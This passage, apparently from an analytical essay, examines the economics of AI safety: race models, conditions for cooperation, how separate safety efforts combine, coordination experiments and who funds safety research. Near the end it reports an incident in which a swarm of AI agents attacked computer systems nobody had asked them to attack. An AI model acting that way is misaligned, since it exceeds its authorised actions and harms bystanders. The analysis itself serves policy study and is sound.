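1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

as long as this is below the risk with no restrictions at all. Here π is the value of winning to the keenest player, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful technology. Suppose winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. Two players then accept a 7 percent chance of catastrophe when α is 3, and 42 percent when α is 30. These are the best cases, because total recklessness is always an equilibrium too.

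With five players, the figures fall to about 4 and 32 percent, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually found that more rivals increased the danger. In Polborn's model, the number of players doesn't change how much each loses in a catastrophe, but a player who slightly loosens its restrictions is less likely to beat four rivals than one. In the main version of Gan's model, each company bears a smaller share of the danger it creates as more companies join, so companies race harder. The models therefore don't support a general preference for more or fewer developers.

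### A catastrophe that cancels out

One might expect a large enough danger to stop a race by itself. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if both sides would suffer equally. Two players choose when to deploy an AI worth V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise each player loses D. The leader pays a cost I, and the follower receives a share S of the value:

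- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player faces the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between them. If the winner takes everything, S is 0 and leading is better once V exceeds I/π. With I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, a player deploys once V passes 20, although it should expect a loss until V reaches 120. If D doubles, the break-even value rises to 220, but a player still deploys once V passes 20.

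The algebra is correct, but the catastrophe cancels out only if a player assumes that its rival will deploy just as dangerously when it holds back. Suppose holding back gave the rival time to make its system safe with probability 0.6. The follower's expected loss would then be 40, so leading would be better only above V = 40, and doubling D would raise that threshold to 60.

Tan's assumption that the rival will accelerate also explains why Tan disagrees with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. According to Tan, they find that cooperation can last when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In their model, the players can still decide whether to cooperate.

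Different beliefs also make D matter to the decision again, sometimes with the opposite effect. Suppose a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.4. Deploying first then seems to save it 20 in expected losses, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". That is more than the cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing. Two developers can both believe this about each other, and then a greater fear of catastrophe makes them race faster.

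### How realistic the assumptions are

Most of these results weaken when second place is worth something. Halving the importance of speed in Gan's contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. In Tan's model, if the follower gets half the value, its rival has no reason to rush. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that later entrants can often use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line, although companies in an endless race would still have reasons to stay ahead.

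The models also leave out reputation. If customers preferred careful developers, care could win business and the position term would change sign. Proponents of a "race to the top" hope for this, but Askell and colleagues see two obstacles: buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and many of the people it could harm are not customers.

Most of the models also overstate how precisely developers know the risk. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, was willing to continue only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. Calculations gave a slightly lower figure. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. When estimates vary widely, the developer with the lowest one has the most reason to press ahead, and its rivals then feel pressure to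 follow.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, identify five conditions that help companies to be careful together. The stag hunt above shows how each works. In that game, a developer needed to be 62.5 percent confident that its rival would be careful. The table changes one payoff at a time by $0.5 billion.

| Condition | Change in the stag hunt | Confidence needed |
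|---|---|---|
| High trust | None: the developer is more confident to begin with | 62.5% |
| Shared upside | Joint care is worth more | 52% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 53% |
| Low advantage | Being careless alone gains less | 52% |
| Shared downside | Joint carelessness costs more | 53% |

All four payoff changes together reduce the confidence needed to 21 percent. But in the prisoner's dilemma, even complete trust would not be enough, because a developer certain that its rival will be careful still gains $0.3 billion by being careless. In 2026, several AI executives called for a slower pace. Such calls can therefore help in a stag hunt by changing what companies expect of each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change as well.

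Askell and colleagues suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Oversight mainly builds trust, while rewards change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the reward would have to be worth more than $0.3 billion to each developer.

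## How separate efforts combine: total, weakest link, best shot and threshold

In the game with five developers, a billion dollars prevented the same harm whoever spent it, but many remedies don't work that way. In the stag hunt, one developer's care was useless unless its rival was careful too, while in chicken either developer's care was enough for both. How efforts combine changes who has a reason to pay, and therefore what a government or donor should pay for.

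### Four rules

Economists traditionally treated the level of a public good as the sum of its contributors' efforts (total), but since the 1980s they have also studied goods that depend on the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). A fourth rule (threshold) covers goods that are provided either in full or not at all.

- summation: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
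- best shot: G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- threshold: G = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, and G = 0 otherwise

Donations to a relief fund add up, so the total matters. A dyke around an island protects it only as well as its lowest stretch, which is the weakest link. Vaccine research is a best-shot case, because one good formula makes the second-best unnecessary. A bridge has a threshold, because it can't carry traffic until it is complete.

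Suppose three developers contribute 8, 5 and 2 units of effort. The table shows what they produce together and how that changes if one of them adds a unit.

| Rule | Level now | If the 8 becomes 9 | If the 5 becomes 6 | If the 2 becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best shot | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Threshold of 16 | Nothing | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |

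Under the weakest-link rule, the middle developer could cut its effort from 5 to 2 without changing the outcome. Under best shot, its effort makes no difference unless it exceeds 8. With a threshold of 16, the three developers are one unit short, so one more unit from any of them would provide the entire good. With a threshold of 20, that unit alone would achieve nothing.

### Who pays when costs and benefits differ

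The economist Hal Varian applied the first three rules to the reliability of computer systems, whose users differ in how much they lose from a failure and how much it costs them to prevent one. His results depend on each user's ratio of benefit to cost.

Suppose again that returns diminish: effort starts out preventing $10 billion of harm per unit, and this falls steadily by $1 billion with each further unit. Developer A would suffer half of the harm, and B and C a quarter each. A unit of effort costs A and B $1 billion, but it costs C, whose staff have less experience, $1.5 billion. Each wants the level of safety at which

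its share of the harm × (10 − G) = its cost per unit.

That gives 8 units for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. The same three developers then end up in very different places.

| Rule | What can last if each decides alone | Group's net gain | Best possible net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | A supplies 8 and the others nothing | $40 billion | $40.5 billion, at level 9 |
| Weakest link | All three match one another at any level from 0 to 4 | $0 to $18 billion | $21.1 billion, at level 6.5 |
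| Best shot | A alone supplies 8, or B alone 6, or C alone 4 | $40, $36 or $26 billion | $40.5 billion, at level 9 |

Under summation, the developer with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for everything, as in Olson's privileged group. A spends $8 billion and avoids $24 billion of harm, while B and C each avoid $12 billion of harm without spending anything.

Under the weakest-link rule, no developer can free-ride in this way, because one that cuts its effort below the others' also cuts its own protection. Nor does any developer gain by doing more than the others, so any common level from zero to 4 can last. The ceiling is 4 because C has the lowest ratio. If the three were identical, each with a third of the harm and a cost of $1 billion per unit, each would want 7 units, which would also be best for the group. A weakest-link good can therefore be undersupplied because the contributors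 don't trust one another to reach the higher level, or because one of them doesn't want to go that high.

Best-shot goods need only one supplier, and the difficulty, as in the game of chicken, is deciding which. A is the best choice. But if A expects B to supply 6 units, it will leave the work to B, because it then avoids $21 billion of harm for free, compared with a net $16 billion from supplying 8 units itself. Even C could end up as the supplier, since A would only break even by supplying the good instead.

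A threshold good can fail through either distrust or free riding. Suppose an agreement among ten states works only if at least six join. Each state that joins gives up 1 unit of benefit, and success gives every state 3 units, whether or not it joined. A state gains by joining only if exactly five others join, so it should join if it thinks the chance of that is above one in three. The outcome is stable if no state joins, or if exactly six join and the other four benefit without joining.

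### Which rule fits which remedy

Few remedies for AI risk follow one rule exactly, but most are closer to one than to the others.

| Remedy | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering an alignment method | Best shot | Everyone can use the best method, and inferior ones add little |
| Adoption of the method by every frontier developer | Weakest link | Harm can come from the one developer that leaves it out |
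| Joint restraint, such as not building a dangerous capability | Weakest link | One defector can undo it for everybody |
| Society's capacity to adapt | Summation | Each trained official or better-defended hospital adds something |
| An agreement that needs a critical mass of signatories | Threshold | Below the minimum, members pay without changing how others behave |

Discovery is a best-shot good only once people know which method worked. Before then, it is worth having different approaches. If two independent teams each have a 40 percent chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. Giving both budgets to a single team would improve the odds only if that team's chance of success were higher than 64 percent.

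Restraint is a weakest-link effort when one party can do the damage alone. In Polborn's model of competing players, for example, the loosest restrictions determine the risk for everyone. Restraint against a gradual loss of human influence depends more on the total, because each refusal adds something. If one ministry replaces its officials with AI and a hundred others do not, people keep most of their influence. Competition may still make refusal hard to sustain, but that incentive problem is separate from how the efforts combine.

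Efforts to adapt mostly add up, but institutions that share a network can depend on its weakest link. A well-defended hospital still loses power if the grid operator's systems fail. Much of the benefit stays local. A city that retrains its workers, for example, keeps most of the gain. Free riding should therefore be a smaller problem for local adaptation than for research that anyone can copy.

Shipping offers a precedent for the threshold case. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes how the MARPOL treaty limited oil releases from tankers through a technical standard that became more worthwhile to each country as others adopted it. An AI testing standard could work similarly if cloud companies supported it once enough of their customers asked for it. After that, the benefits of joining would be enough to justify it.

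Blomquist and colleagues have their own classification, with three types and no threshold. They suggest that formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) and better ways of making models robust could be best-shot goods. They treat basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction as a weakest-link good, like disease surveillance, because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger people everywhere. Both placements seem right.

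Their example of an aggregate good, jointly developing standards for assessing safety, is harder to accept. They compare it to regulating ozone-damaging chemicals, which needed comprehensive participation, and warn that developers may move to places with weaker rules. But under a pure summation rule, a group with a missing contributor loses only that contributor's share. If one absentee can undermine the whole arrangement, it is closer to a weakest link. Writing the standard is arguably a best-shot task, since one good draft can serve everyone. Summation does fit ozone-damaging emissions, which add up in the atmosphere wherever they come from.

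### One method from invention to adoption

The way efforts combine can also change over the life of a single remedy. With a method for catching deception in AI models, for example, the best attempt matters most until someone discovers the method. Once it is public, its benefit depends on who uses it.

Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period, that the method cuts this to 1 percent, and that the five risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then:

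| Developers using the method | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One | 35% |
| Four | 13.5% |
| Five | 5% |

Every adoption helps, so this isn't a pure weakest-link good. But the fifth adoption removes almost two-thirds of the risk that remains after four, much more than the four careful developers could remove through further effort. Even if they cut their own risk to zero, the total would still be 10 percent because of the fifth developer.

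Other rules can apply between these stages. Users improve a shared testing tool by reporting faults, and the improvement depends on the total of their reports. A cloud company may build the tool into its service only when the number of customers who want it reaches a threshold.

The shift from invention to adoption also limits what a rich actor can do alone. The United States might gain enough from a discovery to justify paying for all of it, but however much it spends on its own developers, it can't install the method in a foreign laboratory that doesn't want it. Having more developers makes a discovery more likely, but it also makes it more likely that at least one will be slow to adopt the method.

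### Minimum effort in the laboratory

In theory, weakest-link goods should be among the easier ones to supply, because nobody gains by doing less than everyone else. The classic experiment, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, gave a less hopeful answer. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and saw the group's lowest choice after every round. A player's pay in dollars was

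0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

People started out fairly hopeful. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, reports that 31 percent of first choices were 7 and 2 percent were 1. Even so, the groups' choices fell towards the lowest number. According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, none of the seven groups reached a minimum above 4 in ten rounds, and the minimum never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds.

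Size was such a handicap because the more players there are, the more confident a player has to be in each of the others. For a player choosing between 7 and 1, the high effort is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else also chooses 7 is above 50 percent. With 15 others deciding independently, each has to be more than 95 percent likely to choose 7. With four others, as among five developers, the figure is 84 percent. Van Huyck and his co-authors also had people play in random pairs, where the figure is only 50 percent, and Crawford notes that efforts there showed little or no trend.

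Crawford also describes later games in which pay depended on the group's median effort, so a few low choices did no damage. Those groups stayed at whatever median they began with. When 18 people first had to bid for nine places in the game, all eight groups reached the highest effort within three to five rounds. The players had bid so much that only the best outcome would repay them, so each could infer what the others intended to do. An arrangement that can tolerate a few people who do little, or that requires a large commitment at the start, is therefore likely to hold up better than one that depends on everyone acting in good faith.

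Talking does not reliably get groups to high effort. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit recount an experiment in which groups of nine announced their intended efforts before each round, and only one group in eight kept to the top effort throughout. In their own study of 210 students, a written instruction to choose the top effort worked in groups that stayed together, but only if the experimenter also read it aloud, so that everyone knew the others had heard it. In reshuffled groups, only a bonus for success worked. Earlier work they cite found that small bonuses did as well as large ones, and that large groups could succeed if they began as pairs and added members slowly.

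Frontier developers are few and meet repeatedly, so they resemble the groups that stayed together. But the students knew the exact payoffs and could see that everyone gained from high effort, whereas developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. The students also had no customers to win by being careless, so they lacked an incentive that could turn their game into a prisoner's dilemma.

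A binding promise could remove the need for trust. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) shows that players can sustain the highest effort if each commits to match the lowest effort among the others. Such a player never does more than the least careful of the rest, so the promise is safe to make. Computer code would enforce it by holding deposits and releasing them automatically. This suits goods that people fund with money. The effort a company puts into careful testing is much harder to measure automatically, so the scheme would need inspectors or some other trusted measure.

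### Known and unknown thresholds

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a threshold good in a game about climate risk, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats. Six players each received €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing that money, depending on the version. Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the chance of loss was 90 percent.

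Some of those failures were sensible. An equal share of the target was €20, which left each player with €20 for certain if the group reached it. If everybody gave nothing, a player could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €4 when it was 90 percent. So at 10 percent the players were better off accepting the risk. Only in the 90 percent version did groups fail to buy something clearly worth its price.

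Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment isolates the effect of not knowing where the threshold is. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip anyone bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

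| | Threshold known to be 150 chips | Threshold drawn at random between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided the loss | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average chips bought by a group | Just over 150 | Just under 80 |
| Average pledge per person | About 15 | About 16 |

Half of the groups in each column also faced uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference. Uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation, even though people pledged slightly more than before.

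The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine members have bought 135 chips. A student who skips the last five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold, so the student does better by keeping the pledge. When the threshold is unknown, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by at most 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, the buyer gains at most €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1, even though the chip is worth up to €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the coordination problem back into the ordinary contribution game.

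Even with the known threshold, two groups failed because one member in each gave far less than promised. The costs were also modest, with a fair share of €6 against a loss of €15. In Milinski's game the fair share was half of a player's money, which may be one reason fewer groups succeeded.

This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows what level of capability would make a model uncontrollable, or how much influence people could lose before they were unable to regain it. A government can set a figure, such as an amount of computing power above which special rules apply, but a company that doubts the danger begins there has no extra reason to stop at that figure unless crossing it brings a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators similarly wanted science to determine their limit because one chosen by politicians would not be credible.

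### Matching the payment to the rule

Money can achieve nothing if funders are wrong about how separate efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn against pressing individual firms on problems that need international coordination, and against negotiating treaties over things that one organisation could do alone.

For a weakest-link good, the best use of money is often to help the least able contributor. In the example with A, B and C, all three could settle at 4 units because C would pay for no more. If A offered C $0.5 billion for each unit beyond the fourth, C would go up to 6 and the others would match it. The subsidy would cost A $1 billion but leave it $2 billion better off after paying for its own extra effort, so A has a selfish reason to pay its competitor. B and C would each gain $0.5 billion.

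*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, gives another reason for rivals to share some safety research. A few prominent accidents anywhere could cause enough unease to deprive everyone of a technology's benefits.

Helping a laggard with safety may also make it a stronger competitor. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish work that can be shared with little risk of this, such as testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms, from work that tends to improve the models themselves, such as alignment research and gains in reliability. A leader would be wise to share the first kind first. If the weakest link is a developer that is able to be careful but prefers not to be, subsidies won't help and a penalty is needed.

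Best-shot goods need concentrated funding and a clear decision about who does the work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a joint safety project on the scale of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. One large budget can still support several independent teams, but dividing it evenly among all countries would be a mistake if that left most teams too small to make the discovery.

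A funder can also create a threshold where none exists naturally. In the original game, five developers each lost $0.4 billion by contributing $1 billion, so none contributed. A trustee could instead hold their contributions, spending the money only if all five pay and otherwise returning it. Each developer would then gain $2 billion if everyone paid and nothing if anyone refused. This makes paying the best choice for each developer without a subsidy or a fine.

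The weakness is the trustee's promise to cancel. If one developer refuses, the other four would still gain $1.4 billion each by going ahead without it, and the holdout would gain $2.4 billion without paying. A developer that expects the others to go ahead will refuse, so the arrangement works only if the four cannot change the terms afterwards, even though all of them would want to.

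## Who gains from safety research

In the game with five developers, each received a fifth of the benefit from every contribution. Real research varies far more. A fix that stops a coding assistant from deleting a customer's files brings in sales, while a study of how AI weakens voters' influence may bring its funder nothing. Economists call the share of an investment's benefit that the investor can keep its appropriability. If a company keeps a share θ of the *R* dollars of benefit that each dollar of research produces, it passes Olson's test for paying alone when

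θR > 1.

Suppose a reliability project costs $100 million and is worth $300 million in all, half of which the developer keeps through higher sales. The developer makes a $50 million profit. A method for catching deception also costs $100 million and is worth $3 billion, but the developer would keep only 2 percent of that, or $60 million, and so would lose $40 million. It will fund the first project and not the second, even though the second is worth ten times as much.

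### The commercial case for safety

People who expect companies to fund safety research by themselves think that θ is often large. Their best example is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers wanted to make systems follow human intentions, and the method also improved the product. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) cites research in which model-generated feedback improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with human feedback alone.

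Unsafe products can also cost their developers money. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that optimists about AI safety point to the civil or criminal liability companies could face for unsafe products. A developer that avoids a lawsuit, or the loss of a large customer, keeps that benefit for itself.

Rivals may eventually copy a safety method, but its inventor can profit before they do. If a safer model brings in an extra $20 million a month until competitors catch up, a method that cost $100 million to develop pays for itself in five months. Publishing the method immediately would give up much of that income, unless publishing also brought in revenue.

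### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that it does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", which works roughly as follows:

1. A company adopts a responsible practice, publishes the technical methods behind it and shares its analyses of the risks.
2. Some job candidates choose the company because of that practice.
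3. They tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Amodei says he asks every such recruit to do this.
4. After a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.
5. Rivals adopt the practice, and the public uses the published analyses to oversee the industry.

This would reverse the competitive penalty for care, *k* in the condition *a* > 1 + *k*. If a dollar of visible care wins 50 cents' worth of talent or sales, *k* is −0.5, and a developer will pay for care even if the care itself returns only $0.60 per dollar. The practice can also last after every company has adopted it and none has an advantage, because a company that dropped it would lose recruits to the others.

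Job candidates may also be better than customers at judging a company's safety work. Askell and colleagues doubted that buyers could tell how safe a complex system is, but an experienced AI researcher can read a technical paper and see whether the method is serious. The researcher can't see from outside how hard a company looked for faults it would rather not find, so recruitment favours published policies and methods over thankless internal work.

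Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and it supports the strategy of the company he runs. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, some of its safety work was a net commercial loss, even counting the benefits of the race to the top. He acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

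Recruits' leverage may not last either. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR, a non-profit evaluator, credits AI with much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. As models do more of the research, losing a human candidate will matter less.

The mechanism probably works best for practices that a company can realistically adopt alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, whatever its competitors did, but proposed that companies coordinate on slowing the development of capabilities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes from the company's stock-market filing that it will host the evaluators but won't slow down on its own.

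### What a company cannot keep

Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in interpretability and robustness to eventually influence the whole field, although intellectual property rights may delay this. They also warn that calling safety a public good might lead companies to invest less, if others expected them to pay for research and then share the results.

The harm that research prevents is even harder to charge for. Amodei's September essay discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that damage would fall on people and businesses with no connection to the developer.

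Limited liability also caps what shareholders can lose. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a safety measure would cut its chance of causing a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The table assumes that courts make the company pay for all the damage, up to everything it owns.

| Damage from the disaster | Value of the measure to society | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
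| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $10 billion |

If the measure cost $20 billion, society should want it to guard against the larger disaster, but shareholders would not. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, so the cap on shareholders' losses matters only for extreme damage. For smaller harms, the bigger problem is that victims may never win compensation.

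A company may also pay for benefits that it can't keep. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the company's directors. This structure gives the directors a legal basis for funding unprofitable safety research, but it doesn't set an amount. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

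*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power (compute) among customers, capability research and safety research during an 18-month period of rapid progress. In the model, the developer moves some compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. These figures are illustrative and based on another group's scenario. The developer has less service to sell, while the lower risk protects everyone, including people who use its rivals' products.

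### Who would pay for each kind of work

The commercial argument is right about safety research that improves a product, and the public-good argument is right about research that mainly protects outsiders.

| Work | What the developer gains | Who else gains | Most likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | Sales and fewer complaints | Users, and rivals that copy it | Developers |
| Misuse filters | Fewer scandals and lawsuits | Potential victims | Developers, if misuse would cost them enough |
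| Interpretability | Easier debugging and sometimes better models | Everyone whom a safer model protects | Developers, with donors funding open research |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Early warning | The public and regulators | Governments and donors, with access from developers |
| Research on structural harm | Some reputation and influence | Society as a whole | Governments and donors |

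Misuse filters can be worth more to a company than to society. Suppose a filter turns away 100 would-be attackers, and 60 of them carry out their attacks with a less careful company's model instead. The first company avoids all 100 scandals, but society avoids only 40 attacks. The company might then have enough commercial incentive to pay for the filter, even though most of the danger remains.

Monitoring is more expensive because it uses computing power whenever the model runs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that overhead applied to everything a company did, the same chips would do about 17 percent less useful work. That loss would fall entirely on the company, not on rivals without the monitoring.

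Evaluations are unusual in that the buyer may dislike the result. Suppose a test for dangerous capabilities costs $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a problem that delays a release and loses the developer $500 million in sales. The expected loss is $50 million, ten times the price of the test. A developer that would suffer little of the harm from a dangerous model therefore has a reason to choose an easier test or skip it, even if someone else pays for the test.

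This is a good argument for independent evaluators, but they still need the developer's cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it model access and free usage.

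Research on structural harm has no natural customer. If an institute wanted $20 million to track how much influence people lose as employers and governments replace them with AI, a developer that funded the work would not gain sales from the results. Its rivals could read the findings for free, and the findings might lead to rules that restrict its business. Companies that use AI can pay for a more reliable model, but no supplier can sell them a product that preserves workers' bargaining power across society.

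Fear of lawsuits won't create a buyer for safety research either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) observes that responsibility for systemic harms is spread across so many actors that the usual ways of holding people to account are inadequate. If nobody can successfully claim for such harm, insurers have no reason to fund research that prevents it. Governments represent many of the people who would benefit, but others live abroad or have not been born, and the worst effects may be several elections away.

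Some of this research does attract funding. A labour ministry will pay for employment forecasts, and a defence ministry may pay for ways to verify an arms agreement. Developers also fund some of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and where computing power goes. Anthropic thus paid for public information about a structural problem. A company might fund such work from conviction, or to improve its reputation and influence future rules, but either way it chooses which questions to fund and which data to release.

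### When safety work improves capability

Research that makes a model both safer and more capable is easier to fund, because the developer can sell the improvement. The overlap also gives the developer a reason to keep the research secret. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap a "safety-capability paradox", since many safety measures also depend on advanced capabilities to work. They find both alignment research and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided) hard to separate from capability.

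The overlap makes it difficult to tell what a company has paid for. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, found that more capable models scored higher on many safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore report progress on safety without having done anything specifically to make its models safer. The models tested are now old, but the warning still applies to any safety measure that rises with general ability. Reliability research still has value, but companies would probably have paid for that progress anyway for commercial reasons, so counting it as a contribution to the public good exaggerates how much they give up.

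Evidence about danger can be commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

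In the earlier pilot with four companies, METR reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that it flagged. The pilot assessed the risk from agents inside the companies, whereas the later assessment looked at how quickly a company was improving its models and why. Evidence about those improvements is likely to be more useful to a competitor.

Even if Anthropic's explanation is correct, a public good could still be undersupplied. If the evidence would help other developers move faster, publishing it could make the race more dangerous. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered. They also can't check METR's reasoning, which is a loss because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did secure the right to say when redactions affected its findings,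 so readers at least know that something important is missing.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive safety work through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of it. METR's assessment resembles that arrangement. The public could learn the result, but other researchers cannot build on the evidence because they have not seen it.

### What researchers and funders get out of it

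University researchers can't charge for a safety method they publish, but they can use it to win a job, a grant or a promotion. This credit motivates them to produce some public goods that companies would neglect. But credit depends more on novelty than on the harm prevented, so a clever new attack on a famous model may help a career more than years of maintaining a testing tool. Research on structural harm also spans economics, political science and computer science, and a hiring committee in one field may give little credit for work in another.

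Outside researchers also need access to the systems they study. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that academic and non-profit projects struggled to match the private sector's resources. Amodei now describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If that is right, the companies that own the models largely decide who can do some of the most valuable safety research. Even an evaluator that takes no money from these companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it can't continue its work without access.

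Philanthropists can fund work that nobody could sell, but this field has few large donors, so a researcher with an unusual idea has few places to seek funding. If each funder had a 30 percent chance of backing the idea, having three independent funders instead of one would raise its chance of being funded to 66 percent. But the donors may not be independent of one another. Mills reports distrust of safety evaluators because of their close ties to the industry and because AI research draws on a shared pool of investors and funders.

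Taxes can fund a government institute, but many of its benefits go to other countries. Britain produces about 3 percent of world output. Suppose it received the same share of the benefit from a published testing method. If its government counted only British gains, it would find the method worth funding only if each pound spent prevented more than about £33 of harm worldwide. Britain still created one of the first AI safety institutes, perhaps because it also expected to gain expertise, influence over international rules and early warning of threats to its own security.

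### What the spending figures count

Published figures on safety spending measure different things, and none covers the whole field. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the company's estimate covers a single week. The table lists it alongside grants, public money and two much larger sums: a Goldman Sachs forecast that Mills cites and Mowshowitz's figure for Anthropic's computing contracts.

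| Source of the money or compute | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% of research and development compute | Safety work, but not staff or the compute that serves customers |
| Open Philanthropy, early 2025 | About $40 million | Money offered in one call for technical safety proposals |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, October 2023 | More than $10 million | Initial money for a safety research fund, including philanthropic gifts |
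| British government, April 2023 | £100 million | Initial money for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute |
| Investment in scaling AI, forecast in 2026 | More than $7 trillion over five years | Spending across the industry, including capacity to serve customers |
| Anthropic's compute commitments, October 2026 | Roughly $800 billion | Agreements for future computing power for all uses |

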